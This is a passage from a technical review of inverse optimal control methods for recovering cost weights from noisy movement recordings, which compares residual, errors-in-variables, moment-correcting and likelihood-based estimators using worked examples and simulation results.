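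The added noise had little effect on the weights. It distorted them less than making the legs in the observer's model 10% too heavy, assuming a walking speed 10% too high, or including three irrelevant costs in the method. Noise produced the largest mismatch between the recorded and reconstructed steps, but this is expected if the method recovered the true cost, because a realistic step cannot reproduce random errors. A poor fit to a noisy recording therefore does not necessarily mean that the weights are wrong.

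Rebula and colleagues suggest that the adjustment step made the method robust, because forcing a movement to obey mechanics smooths it. The type of noise may also have helped. Each signal received its own errors, as in Colombel's milder condition, so the test probably did not include the full effect of differentiating noisy positions. Both studies report the overall size of the errors in the weights, so they do not test whether raw data make the smoothness weight too low.

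Rebula and colleagues warn that their method could still attribute errors to preferences. It compares the original, noisy recording with smoothed alternatives, and if a candidate cost happens to explain the difference, its weight will change. They propose first replacing a very noisy recording with the closest movement that the model can make. Like other kinds of curve fitting, this could also remove real features of the movement that the model cannot reproduce.

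## Estimators that treat the recorded movement as uncertain

Residual methods check whether the recording is optimal, which a noisy recording almost never is. The usual remedy is to estimate the person's true movement together with the cost. The estimated movement must be exactly optimal for the estimated weights and as close as possible to the recording. Any remaining difference is treated as noise, not as evidence about preferences. This works well for camera errors, but less well for muscle errors, because people notice and correct those.

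### The remedy for a single command

Take the actor who looks one step ahead, starts at a distance x from the target and issues one command u. The observer records both with independent errors, whose standard deviations are σₓ and σᵤ. For each recorded pair, the observer finds the nearest pair that satisfies the optimality condition q(x + u) + ru = 0, measuring distance in units of the noise. The best weights make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. Each squared distance works out as

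[q(x + u) + ru]² / [(q + r)²σᵤ² + q²σₓ²]

The numerator is the squared residual, and the denominator is the amount that recording errors add to it on average. A residual method uses only the numerator, so it can lower the total by shrinking a weight that multiplies noise. Here that doesn't help, because the denominator shrinks too. The scale of the weights also has no effect, since doubling q and r multiplies both numerator and denominator by four. Two researchers who fix different weights therefore get the same ratio of q to r.

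The observer needs to know the relative size of the errors in the recorded positions and commands. Suppose the true weights are equal, the recorded commands are exact, and error makes up 20% of the variance in the recorded positions. With the correct error sizes, the estimate of r/q converges to the true value of 1. An observer who wrongly assumes that the two errors are equal gets 1.41, only slightly better than the 1.50 from ordinary regression.

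Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, compared a residual method with two versions of this remedy for whole sequences of commands. One version estimates the true commands but takes the recorded starting state as exact. The other estimates the starting state as well. For the one-step actor, with unlimited data and the correct noise sizes, the three methods give these values of r/q, whose true value is again 1:

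| Noisy variable (80% of variance real) | Residual method, r fixed at 1 | Estimated commands, recorded start | Estimated commands and start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position x | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Command u | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

For linear dynamics and quadratic costs without limits on the movement, Menner and Zeilinger prove that the version that estimates the start gives the true weights in expectation, apart from their scale. They also ran 1,000 simulated trials for every combination of 13 noise levels in the start and 13 in the commands, with a cost that penalised position, velocity, the command and changes in the command. Errors grew fastest with the residual method, and estimating the start helped even when the recorded start was nearly exact. On a linear system, the version that estimates the start took a median of 3.1 seconds, compared with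 0.15 seconds for the residual method. However, they measured the error in the predicted commands, which can be accurate even when the weights are wrong.

### Several recordings of the same movement

Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, treat the general case as a regression. They stack all the commands of a movement into one vector, U. Together with the starting state and the known dynamics, U determines the whole movement. The optimality condition is then

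J(U)β = 0

β contains the cost weights and a multiplier for each limit on the movement, such as a maximum command. J(U) contains the derivatives of each cost term and each limit with respect to each command. For the one-step actor, J(U) has the entries x + u and u (leaving out a factor of 2), and β is (q, r). Their product is the familiar residual.

This regression is an errors-in-variables problem, because its outcome is exactly zero and all the noise is in the explanatory variables, J(U). To correct the resulting bias, Rickenbach and colleagues assume that the observer has several recordings, U₁, U₂ and so on, each equal to the same optimal sequence U* plus its own random error.

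Their total least squares version looks for the U and β that minimise

Σ (U − U_d)ᵀ Σᵤ⁻¹ (U − U_d), subject to J(U)β = 0

The sum runs over the recordings U_d, and Σᵤ is the covariance of the noise. The algorithm starts from a guess for U, estimates Σᵤ from the spread of the recordings around that guess, solves for a new U and β, and repeats. It does not require knowing the distribution of the noise.

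For a given Σᵤ, the sum depends on U only through its distance from the average recording. The method therefore replaces the average recording with the nearest movement that is optimal for some cost. If the recordings are one sequence plus errors, the average alone would also converge to the true movement, so the optimality requirement mainly helps when there are few recordings.

The Bayesian version assumes normally distributed noise and starts from prior distributions for the true commands, the weights and the noise covariance. It treats the optimality condition as one more measurement, so J(U)β must be zero within a small tolerance. A sampler then repeatedly draws weights given the current commands, commands given those weights and the recordings, and a covariance given the spread of the recordings. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the sampler cannot draw commands directly, so it proposes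 candidates and accepts or rejects them. After many rounds, the draws approximate the joint posterior distribution of all three. Rickenbach and colleagues start from the average of the draws and search for the most probable commands and weights that respect the limits.

They prove that both versions are consistent if the dynamics and limits are linear, the costs are quadratic, the noise averages to zero, and the solver finds the global minimum. The proof shows that, with unlimited recordings, the true commands and weights minimise the criterion, but not that they are the only solution that does. Setting every weight to zero also satisfies J(U)β = 0, and several different costs may explain the same movement. The observer must therefore fix the scale and record a movement that distinguishes the costs. The theorem covers Todorov's hand on a line, but not a two-joint arm, whose dynamics are nonlinear.

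Rickenbach and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, with ten repetitions at each noise level. The table shows the average root-mean-square error in the weights. The true weights lie between 3 and 10 for the first two systems and between 0.1 and 10 for the third.

| System | Noise, % of mean command | Residual method | Bayesian version | Total least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
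| Mass on a spring | 5 | 2.78 | 0.16 | – |
| Mass on a spring | 20 | 2.08 | 0.55 | – |
| Steered vehicle | 5 | 3.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Steered vehicle | 20 | 3.18 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Glucose control | 5 | 0.12 | – | 0.09 |
| Glucose control | 20 | 0.24 | – | 0.12 |

The corrected estimates are better throughout, but a run took about one to two minutes and the solver needed careful tuning. The residual method's error for the spring and the vehicle does not grow with the noise. If the noise bias described above were the main cause, quadrupling the noise should make the error much larger. The limits on the commands are a more likely cause.

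### Movements that reach a limit

As in Aswani and colleagues' counterexample, a recording slightly below a limit looks as if the actor chose to stop short, and the residual method changes the weights to fit that apparent choice. A noisy recording almost never lies exactly at the limit, so even a small error is enough to cause this mistake. That would explain why more noise made little difference.

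In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger address this problem by replacing the limit with a penalty for exceeding it, averaged over the noise. The averaged penalty rises gradually instead of starting abruptly at the limit. Its slope is the probability that a noisy recording would exceed the limit, so the limit has half its full effect when the average recording lies on it and almost none when the average is far below. The size of the noise determines how gradually this effect grows, so the observer does not have to choose this.

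With noise at 5% of the mean command, this approach reduced the error in the weights from 8.60 to 0.86 for a simulated pendulum, and from 373 to 0.25 for a steered vehicle. A simpler rule, which treats any recording beyond the limit as if it were at the limit, gave errors of 8.50 and 3.19. But the simpler rule was slightly better for the mass on a spring, with an error of 0.39 against 0.48.

The new method still minimises a residual, which according to the paper generally leaves a bias. But the method averages the optimality conditions over the recordings before squaring them, which removes much of the noise if there are many recordings.

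Ordinary reaches rarely come near a limit, but the correction could matter when people press with nearly their maximum force, as some participants did in the force-sharing experiment with large forces.

### Matching the trajectory

Bilevel fitting is another form of the same remedy, because it compares the recording only with movements that are optimal for some cost. It can also avoid differentiating the noisy recording, because the observer compares recorded and predicted joint angles and takes velocity, acceleration and jerk from the predicted movement, which contains no camera noise.

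Bečanović and colleagues avoid the slow inner loop by replacing it with the control problem's optimality (KKT) conditions. A single search then adjusts the weights and the estimated movement together. It minimises the squared distance between the estimated and recorded joint angles, and requires the estimated movement to satisfy the KKT conditions. This resembles the residual method, but applies the conditions to the estimated movement instead of the recorded one.

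They tested this single-level method on a simulated two-joint arm that reached forward in 1.2 seconds. They added random errors to each joint's angles at 11 levels, from 0.1 to 10 degrees, and gave the method one recording at a time. The method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for a bilevel method. It was probably faster partly because it uses derivatives, while the bilevel method searched for the weights without them.

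The error in the estimated movement grew in proportion to the noise, and the weights had large errors at only a few noise levels. This is much better than the residual method, which had failed on a similar arm with errors of a fraction of a degree. Where the weights were wrong, the estimated movement was sometimes still accurate, because some of the costs are almost interchangeable. Bečanović and colleagues compare this to overfitting and suggest using more than one recording. Different movements would probably help more than repetitions, because two costs that produce similar movements in one reach may produce different ones in another.

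Unlike the bilevel method, the single-level method could also estimate a movement that satisfies the optimality conditions without being optimal, because these conditions hold wherever the slope of the cost is zero, including at maxima and saddle points. This did not happen in the simulations, but they were simple and left out limits on the movement.

### When the person corrects their errors

The simulations so far favoured the estimators, because the researchers made each noisy recording by adding independent errors to an optimal movement. Camera errors fit this model, since an error in one frame does not affect the hand in the next. Menner and Zeilinger also apply the model to people who carry out a plan imperfectly, and Rickenbach and colleagues apply it to demonstrators who are not experts. But a muscle error changes the movement itself, and a person who notices the error changes the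 next command.

If the actor who keeps a hand on a target indefinitely starts with the hand on the target, the best planned sequence is to do nothing. Noise in the muscles pushes the hand away and the actor brings it back, but these movements cancel over many recordings, so the average is a motionless hand. Doing nothing is optimal for every combination of effort and error weights, so J(U)β = 0 holds whatever the weights are. A method that assumes one optimal sequence plus errors therefore can't recover the weights, because all the information about them is in the corrections, which it discards as noise. A regression of the commands on the positions uses these corrections and gives the gain, and hence the ratio of the weights.

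The average reach to a target contains information about the cost. If the muscle noise has a constant size, the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the average reach is the same as a noise-free one, so the estimate is still correct with enough repetitions. With few repetitions, the errors can be large. Suppose a hand starts 10 cm from the target and the actor halves the distance at each step, which corresponds to equal cost weights if the actor looks one step ahead. In the first step, the hand slips and stops 1 cm short of its intended position. Its distances from the target after the first four steps are then 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 cm, instead of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 cm.

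An observer who treats the differences as camera errors fits a smooth approach to these positions. The best fit removes about 44% of the distance at each step, so the observer infers an r/q of 1.25 instead of 1. If the hand slips 1 cm in the other direction, the estimate is about 0.75. But after the first step, the actor removes exactly half of the remaining distance each time, so an observer who looked at the corrections would find the right ratio from either recording.

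A more flexible noise model does not solve this. The observer could estimate the correlations between errors at different steps and would find that an error in one direction tends to precede an adjustment in the other. The fit would then weight the recordings more sensibly, but it would still treat the adjustment as correlated random error rather than a result of the actor's preferences.

Confusing motor noise with measurement noise can also cause a bias that more data does not remove. In the earlier example, the actor holds a hand on the target with equal weights (r/q = 1) and a gain of 0.618, and the observer calculates the commands from the positions. If camera error makes up 20% of the recorded variance and the observer attributes it to the muscles, the apparent gain is 0.694 and r/q comes out as 0.63, as before, so the actor seems to care too little about effort. If instead the camera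 is perfect and all the scatter comes from the muscles, but the observer believes that 20% of the variance is camera error, the observer "corrects" the gain to (0.618 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.523. The inferred r/q is then 1.75, and the actor seems to care too much about effort.

### Separating muscle errors from camera errors

After a muscle error, the hand stays off target until the actor corrects it, so the error affects several recordings in a row, whereas an independent camera error affects only one.

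In the example with 20% camera error, if the recorded position has a variance of 1, the covariance is 0.306 between successive recordings and 0.117 between recordings two steps apart. Camera errors don't affect either covariance because they are independent from frame to frame. The share of a deviation that remains after one step is therefore 0.117/0.306 = 0.382, which gives the correct gain of 1 − 0.382 = 0.618. The observer can also calculate the variance of the true position, 0.306²/0.117 = 0.8, and attribute the remaining 0.2 to the camera. This calculation fails if successive camera errors are correlated, as when a marker slides slowly over the skin.

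Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, treat the general linear-quadratic problem with both kinds of noise. Their actor also continues indefinitely and minimises the average cost per step. The observer knows the dynamics and has noisy recordings of the full state, but no recordings of the commands. The observer need not know the distributions of the two noises, as long as errors at different times are independent and average to zero. Zhang and Ringh construct an estimator of the cost and prove that the feedback gain it implies is consistent. Computing the estimate is a convex optimisation problem, so there are no false local minima, and the problem's size does not grow with the amount of data.

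The cost itself is a different matter. Zhang and Ringh fix the weights on the commands and show that even then different state weights can lead to exactly the same gain. Their example can be read as a hand with position p and velocity v, where the command changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. One actor penalises only p² and the squared command. Another also has the term

α(v² + 2pv)

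for some small positive α. The two actors behave identically. The next position is p + v, apart from noise, and (p + v)² − p² = v² + 2pv. The additional term is therefore just α times the change in squared position during the step. Added up over many steps, these changes cancel except for the first and last positions, which hardly affect an average over an endless task. The observer may thus conclude that a person dislikes fast movement when the person cares only about position.

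This ambiguity does not arise for movements of fixed duration, because the additional terms leave a cost on the final position, which changes the behaviour. But if the model also has a free weight on the final position, that weight can absorb this added cost and the ambiguity returns.

### Correcting averages instead of movements

If the observer knows the distribution of the recording errors, they can correct the data without estimating the true movement. For the one-step actor with equal weights and a mean squared starting distance of 1, the true mean squared command is 0.25. An independent recording error with a variance of 0.0625 raises the recorded value to 0.3125, and the residual method with q fixed at 1 then gives an effort weight of 0.6. Subtracting the known 0.0625 restores the true value, and the method gives an effort weight of 1.

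*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to a much wider class of problems. The method first estimates the moments of the true movement, which are the averages of the states and commands and of their squares, products and higher powers. Recording errors change each moment in a predictable way. For example, if a normally distributed error with variance σ² affects x, the recorded average of x⁴ is the true one plus 6σ² times the true average of x² plus 3σ⁴. The observer can solve such equations for the true moments, starting with the lowest. The dynamics are a second source of information, because they can be used to predict the state's moments at each step from the moments at the step before. The method combines the two sources, giving more weight to the more precise averages.

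To recover the cost from these moments, the method uses a function V(x), the lowest total cost that the actor can expect from state x onwards. For any command, consider the gap

cost of this step + α × expected V at the next state − V(x)

where α is now a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count less. The gap shows how much worse the command is than the best one. It is never negative, and for an optimal actor it is always zero. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cost and a function V that keep the gap non-negative everywhere and make its average over the actual behaviour as small as possible. They also require the gap to be positive somewhere, which excludes a cost of zero.

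For the one-step actor, the gap is (q + r)(u + Lx)². Its average depends only on the averages of x², xu and u², which the observer has already corrected. In general, Wang and colleagues approximate the gap by a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. The unknown weights enter linearly, so this problem is also convex.

The average gap provably converges to zero as the number of recordings and the degree of the polynomials increase. In the limit, the inferred cost therefore makes the actor's behaviour optimal. If several costs would make that behaviour optimal, the inferred weights may not be the true ones.

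The proof needs a number of assumptions:

- The observer knows the dynamics, including the distribution of any random disturbances, and the list of possible cost terms.
- The recordings include both states and commands, and their errors have a known distribution and are independent of the true values.
- States and commands stay within known bounds, and the recordings cover the states that the actor would visit.
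- The actor sees the true state and follows the same rule throughout.

Wang and colleagues simulated a linear system with position and velocity, using 100 random sets of three weights, each scaled to a length of 1. For each set, they generated 256 short movements, with random disturbances during the movement and recording errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both the states and the commands. The estimates of the two state weights were precise and had almost no bias, with average errors of 0.0004 and −0.0005 and standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115.

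The simulation gave the method the exact distribution of the recording errors. In practice, the observer would have to calibrate the equipment, for instance by recording a marker that doesn't move. In the one-step example, overestimating the standard deviation of the error by 10% would raise the effort weight from 1 to 1.11. Errors from sliding markers would be harder to calibrate for, because they depend on how the person moves.

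Motor commands are a bigger difficulty in human movement because, when the observer reconstructs them from recorded positions, they also contain the muscles' errors. An estimator could treat these errors as recording errors if their size were known and constant. But signal-dependent noise grows with the command, so it depends on the true value and the correction no longer holds.

Unlike the other estimators here, Wang and colleagues' framework lets the random disturbances in the dynamics depend on the command. An observer could therefore, in principle, include signal-dependent muscle noise, and the expected cost would then account for the actor's caution. Their linear simulation used disturbances of constant size, so it did not test this.

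The other estimators assume that the dynamics have either no noise or noise of constant size. They would still give the wrong effort weight for the cautious actor from the earlier example, whose true weight is 0.01 but whose average reach matches that of a precise actor with a weight of 0.10. With more recordings, the estimate would converge to 0.10. A consistent estimator converges to the true value only if its model of the actor is right, and these models leave out the actor's reason for being careful.

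## Likelihood methods that model motor noise explicitly

To recognise caution, an observer has to work out how careful a person with noisy muscles should be. This means solving the person's planning problem, including the noise, for every set of cost weights under consideration. Todorov's control model made this practical for simple arm movements, and Schultheis and colleagues built an inverse method on it. In simulated reaches, their method recovers the weights with errors of a few per cent, but the observer has to know in advance how noisy the person's movements are.

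### An actor with noisy commands and noisy senses

In Todorov's model, one equation describes the movement and another describes what the actor senses:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + ξₜ + Σ εᵢ Cᵢ uₜ

yₜ = H xₜ + ωₜ + Σ δᵢ Dᵢ xₜ

The terms ξ and ω are noise of constant size. The εᵢ and δᵢ are random numbers drawn at every step with mean zero and variance one. The matrices Cᵢ turn them into motor noise that grows with the command, and the matrices Dᵢ turn them into sensory noise that grows with the state, for example with a target's distance from the centre of gaze.

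The actor updates its estimate of the state by

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + B uₜ + Kₜ(yₜ − H x̂ₜ) + ηₜ

The first two terms predict the next state. The third moves the prediction towards what the actor sensed, and the filter gain K determines how far. The last term, η, is noise in the estimate itself.

When all the noise has a constant size, this is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, in which the cost affects only the feedback gain L and the noise affects only the filter gain K. When the noise is signal-dependent, meaning that it grows with the command, the two gains depend on each other. A larger command makes the hand's position less certain, so how much the actor should trust its senses depends on the commands it will issue. The best size for those commands depends in turn on how well the actor will notice the errors they cause.

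### Solving for the two gains in turn

Todorov's solution is to hold one set of gains fixed while improving the other. A movement with only two commands shows how this works. The hand starts 10 cm from the target, the effort weight is 0.01 and k is 0.3, as in the earlier examples, and only the final squared distance counts as error. Between the commands, the actor feels where the hand is, with a standard error of 2 cm. (In Todorov's model this sensation would arrive one step later.)

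The last command removes 91% of the distance that the actor believes is left. Just before it, the expected remaining cost is

0.09 × (squared distance) + 0.91 × (squared error in the estimate)

A distance that the actor knows about adds little to the cost, because the last command will remove most of it. An error in the actor's estimate adds ten times as much, because the actor will not correct it. Noise in the first command increases both terms, but it increases the estimation-error term less if the actor relies on its senses.

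Suppose the actor begins by ignoring its senses, so that K is zero. The best plan is then two equal commands of 4.8 cm. But a command of 4.8 cm has a typical error of 1.4 cm, and against this error even a sense that is only accurate to 2 cm is useful, so the best K for this plan is 0.34. With that K, a bolder first command is best, which in turn makes the senses more valuable:

| Round | Filter gain K | Best first command (cm) |
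|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 7.1 |
| Limit | 0.54 | 7.2 |

An actor with perfect senses would issue a first command of 8.3 cm.

For longer movements, Todorov computes the feedback gains from the last step back to the first and the filter gains from the first step forwards, and repeats the two passes. The feedback gain is

L = (R + BᵀSˣB + Σ Cᵢᵀ(Sˣ + Sᵉ)Cᵢ)⁻¹ BᵀSˣA

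This is the earlier formula with a second matrix, Sᵉ, which measures how much errors in the actor's estimate will add to the expected cost. No pass can raise the expected cost, so the procedure must converge. It converged quickly in 10 models of motor experiments and 200 random ones. For 15 of these models, Todorov also started the procedure from 100 random sets of filter gains, and it always ended at the same solution. Todorov conjectures that this solution is always the best one but could not prove it.

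The filter gains have to be fixed before the movement starts. An ideal actor would adjust them during the movement, for instance by relying more on its senses after an unusually large command. Allowing these adjustments lowered the expected cost by only 1.9% in the models of motor experiments, but by 31% in random systems that were unstable without control. Limbs are stable without control, so the restriction probably matters little for reaching.

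Noise in the actor's estimate is a more serious problem. Todorov's derivation assumes that the true state is, on average, equal to the actor's current estimate. Damiani and colleagues point out that this cannot hold when a random fluctuation shifts the estimate, because the hand does not move with it. The algorithm still reaches the right solution when there is no such internal noise, but otherwise its solution can be far from optimal. In a simulated reach where internal noise made up about 10% of the total, their corrected algorithm lowered the expected cost by up to 90%.

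Damiani and colleagues' corrected numerical algorithm responds to internal noise by making weaker corrections, while Todorov's feedback gains hardly respond to it. Someone using Todorov's algorithm to infer the costs of a person with high internal noise would therefore probably mistake sensibly weak corrections for a dislike of effort. Todorov's algorithm is hard to replace because an inverse method has to solve the control problem for every candidate cost, and the corrected algorithm took about four hours for one reach, compared with a few minutes for Todorov's. Damiani and colleagues also derived a version that is about as fast as Todorov's, but for systems with several state variables they have so far worked it out only without signal-dependent noise.

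### From recorded positions to a likelihood

The last recorded position of the hand is not enough to predict the next one, because the next command depends on an estimate that the actor has built up from everything it has sensed so far. Schultheis and colleagues therefore calculate, at every step, a probability distribution over what the actor currently believes. They call this belief tracking. For one candidate set of weights, the procedure is as follows:

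1. Compute the gains L and K with Todorov's algorithm.
2. Insert the command u = −Lx̂ into the equations for the state and the estimate. This gives a joint rule for how the two change.
3. Apply the rule to the recorded state and to the current distribution over the actor's estimate, to predict the next state and the next estimate.
4. Look up how probable the prediction made the state that came next in the recording. This is the score for the step.
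5. Use that recorded state to update the distribution over the actor's estimate, and return to step 3.

The likelihood of the weights is the product of the scores over all steps and all recordings. An optimiser then searches for the weights with the highest likelihood.

The prediction in step 3 has no simple form. The observer is unsure what the actor believes, and therefore how large the command was. The motor noise is proportional to that unknown command, so it is a product of two normally distributed quantities, which is not itself normally distributed. Schultheis and colleagues replace the prediction with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, which keeps every later step simple.

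In an example with one time step and one state variable, the recorded hand position is 10 cm from the target, and the observer thinks the actor's own estimate is also 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The candidate weights imply a gain of one half, and k is 0.1. The predicted next position is then 5 cm from the target, with a variance of 0.50 cm². Half of this variance comes from uncertainty about the actor's belief and half from motor noise.

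Suppose the hand arrives at 4 cm, having moved 1 cm further than predicted. The muscles may have overshot, or the actor may have thought the hand was further away than it was. Both explanations contribute equally to the variance, so the observer attributes half of the extra centimetre to each. An extra half-centimetre of command corresponds to an extra centimetre of believed distance, so the actor probably thought the hand was 11 cm away and expected it to arrive at 5.5 cm. If the actor now feels the hand near 4 cm and moves its estimate 30% of the way there, it will believe the hand is about 5 cm from the target, so the observer expects a next command of 2.5 cm. An observer who assumed that the actor knew the true position would expect only 2 cm.

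The score for this step is the height of the predicted distribution at 4 cm, which is 0.21. Weights that implied a gain of 0.6 would have predicted exactly 4 cm and scored 0.47, even if the true gain is 0.5. The wrong weights can easily score higher on a single step, so the method needs many steps and usually many movements.

The normal approximation seems to lose little accuracy. Schultheis and colleagues compared it with 10,000 simulated reaches, using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. The divergence was 0.0016 for the approximation and 6.05 for a model with constant noise of the same average size.

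### Where measurement noise enters

So far the observer has known the true state. For real recordings, Schultheis and colleagues add the earlier equation for the recording,

oₜ = S xₜ + U ϑₜ

where S again selects what the cameras capture, ϑ is random, and U sets the size of the measurement noise. Since this noise appears in neither of the other two equations, a larger U makes the observer less sure where the hand was but does not change what the simulated actor does.

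The steps of the calculation remain the same, except that the observer now keeps a joint distribution over the true state and the actor's estimate, and computes the likelihood of the next recording instead of the next state. The cameras do not capture velocity or force, so the observer infers these parts of the state from the dynamics instead of differentiating noisy positions. In one simulation with 20 reaches, the method estimated the actor's beliefs about position, velocity and acceleration quite accurately from noisy positions alone.

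### Tests on simulated movements

The main test uses the simulated reach from earlier, with unknown weights on effort, final velocity and final force. Schultheis and colleagues varied the true values over a grid, generated 100 reaches for each combination, and repeated this ten times. They measured the estimates' root mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, so it reflects relative errors.

| Model used for the inference | Error | Typical factor, if the logarithms are natural |
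|---|---|---|
| Signal-dependent noise | 0.027 | 1.03 |
| Constant noise, set to the average level | 0.702 | 2.0 |
| No signal-dependent noise | 1.766 | 5.8 |

As before, the figures give the size of the errors but not their direction, because an estimate of twice the true value counts as the same error as an estimate of half that value.

The last row probably overstates the harm done by ignoring caution. Todorov's reaching model has no constant motor noise, so removing the signal-dependent part leaves only sensory noise to explain the scatter. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and even a generous one, because an experimenter would need to know the true cost to calculate the average noise of the simulated reaches.

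The error was roughly proportional to the number of reaches raised to the power −0.78, so ten times as many reaches reduced it to about a sixth. When the observer had only positions instead of the full state, the error rose from 0.024 to 0.040 for the effort parameter, but from 0.021 to 0.11 for final velocity and from 0.031 to 0.26 for final force. Movements simulated with these poorer estimates still closely resembled the originals. Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different final penalties produce nearly the same positions in this model.

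They also applied the method to a published model of rapid eye movements, in which the eye turns from −10 to 10 degrees and a single parameter sets the trade-off between the cost of the commands and the distance from the target. For 20 values of this parameter, with 100 repetitions each, the estimates were very close to the true values apart from a few outliers. In a third test, they randomly generated 2,000 control problems, each with five state variables, two commands and two effort weights to recover, and the estimates were again generally close.

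All of these tests favour the method, because they use the same model, with the same noise levels, to generate the data and to interpret them. They show that the calculation works and that the recordings contain enough information to determine the weights, but not how well the model describes a real arm.

Schultheis and colleagues used published recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching from a central point to a target and holding its hand there for a reward. They analyzed the horizontal part of the reaches to a target on the right. The recordings contained only positions, so they treated velocity and acceleration as hidden. Reaches simulated with the inferred weights looked convincingly like the real ones.

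This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the monkey's true cost. The position-only simulations showed that movements can match closely even when the inferred penalties on final velocity and force are far from the true ones. The observer's model was also the one Todorov designed for a human reach, apparently with the same 1 kg hand and the same 50% noise in every command. If the monkey's movements were less noisy than the model assumed, the inferred cost would have overestimated the monkey's caution.

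### Estimating the noise as well

Most earlier probabilistic methods modelled only noise of constant size. Chen and Ziebart (2015), in *Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems*, infer cost parameters for an actor with imperfect senses, but not the noise levels. According to Schultheis and colleagues, Chen and Ziebart's method also learns from the actor's commands and sensations, which an experiment on human movement cannot record. The method also cannot represent caution, because it models only constant noise.

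Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, set out to infer the cost and the noise together. Like the faster algorithm that followed it, their method matches the mean and variance of the recorded movements instead of calculating a likelihood. They derive formulas for the mean and variance, so they can test each candidate combination of cost and noise without simulating thousands of movements.

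The search alternates between cost weights and noise levels. It starts with all noise set to zero and finds the best cost weights, then finds the best noise levels for those weights, then returns to the weights. Within each round, it tries a grid of values and gradually narrows it. The fit score is the share of the variation over time that the model accounts for, where 100% is a perfect match.

They tested the method on a simulated reach in two dimensions, with the positions and velocities recorded. With constant noise, the search took about four minutes and matched every mean and variance to at least 99.8%. With signal-dependent noise it took 19.9 hours. The match was still at least 99.6%, except for one variance at 96.5%. But the parameters behind this match were often wrong:

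| Parameter, with signal-dependent noise | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Signal-dependent motor noise | 3% |
| Effort weights | 41% |
| Weights on final force | 64% |
| Weights on final velocity | 98% and 394% |
| Signal-dependent sensory noise | 178% |
| Constant noise in sensing position | over 50,000% |

The estimate of motor noise is encouraging, because an observer needs it to distinguish caution from a dislike of effort. Karg and colleagues conclude that motor noise has the strongest influence on the shape of the mean and the variance. Sensory noise has much less influence, which they attribute to the actor's filter compensating for noisy sensations before they can affect the movement.

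The errors in the cost weights are harder to explain. One final velocity weight came out almost five times too high. Lack of data cannot be the reason, because the method received the exact mean and variance of the simulated movements, as if from an unlimited number of reaches. The true parameters would therefore have scored exactly 100%. Either the search stopped before finding them, or very different parameters score almost as well. With constant noise, the same procedure recovered the effort weight in one direction to within 4%, although it had to estimate 14 noise parameters at the same time. (In the other direction, the weights on final position, final velocity and effort were off by nearly the same factor, so their ratios were still about right. Without signal-dependent noise, the two directions are separate problems, and each has its own arbitrary scale.)

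Schultheis and colleagues estimated three parameters and knew the noise, while Karg and colleagues estimated eight cost weights and 16 noise parameters, so these numbers are not a fair comparison of likelihoods with matching means and variances. A likelihood does use more of the data, though. It accounts for how each movement unfolds from step to step, including how the actor responds to a particular error, which the mean and variance at each moment leave out.

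The faster algorithm that Karg and colleagues published in 2023 still requires the observer to know the dynamics, the possible cost terms and the form of the noise, and it leaves out noise in the actor's estimate. *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) applied this approach to people. It identified each participant's cost and noise parameters from recorded movements and used them to design an automatic controller that shares a task with the person and can either preserve or reduce the person's natural variability. For this purpose, the model mainly has to predict the person's movements well, which it could do even if some of the weights were wrong.

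### How much the observer has to know in advance

The main objection to the experiments by Schultheis and colleagues is that they treat the noise levels and the dynamics as known. An observer who already knows a person's noise levels has solved a large part of the problem of telling caution from preference.

They answer that the cost is usually the least understood part of an experiment, whereas researchers often have accurate models of the dynamics and of people's noise. They add that the method does not depend on this choice. The likelihood is a function of all the parameters, so an observer could in principle maximise it over the noise levels too.

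The reply is convincing about the form of the noise, since many experiments have found that motor noise grows with the command, but less convincing about the amount, which differs between people and even between fingers. In the force-sharing experiment, the left little finger was about twice as noisy as the right index finger, so its k² was about four times as large.

A value from the literature also can't always be used directly, because the coefficient depends on the time step. Todorov's 50% applies separately to each 10-millisecond command. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel over a movement, so the average of 30 equal commands has an error of only about 9%. A researcher who measures the noise of a steady force, or who uses a different time step, has to convert the figure first.

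The single-command example gives an idea of what a wrong value would do. The true effort weight is again 0.01 and the true k is 0.3, and the observer maximises the likelihood of many recorded reaches with k fixed in advance:

| Value of k the observer assumes | Inferred effort weight |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

Assuming too much motor noise drives the estimated effort weight to zero, because the model then predicts more caution than the actor shows. Assuming too little changes the estimate surprisingly little, but only because two errors cancel. The model predicts too little caution, which by itself would raise the estimate. But it also predicts less scatter than the reaches show, and the fit compensates with larger commands, which produce more scatter but correspond to a lower effort weight. There is no reason to expect the same cancellation in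 a movement with many commands and imperfect sensing.

Estimating the noise along with the cost avoids having to guess the noise level, but it makes the search harder. In the reaching model, solving the control problem takes about a second for each candidate set of parameters. Schultheis and colleagues also expect that with many unknown parameters there may no longer be a single best answer. They suggest adding prior knowledge about plausible values. Separate measurements of a person's noise could provide some of that knowledge.

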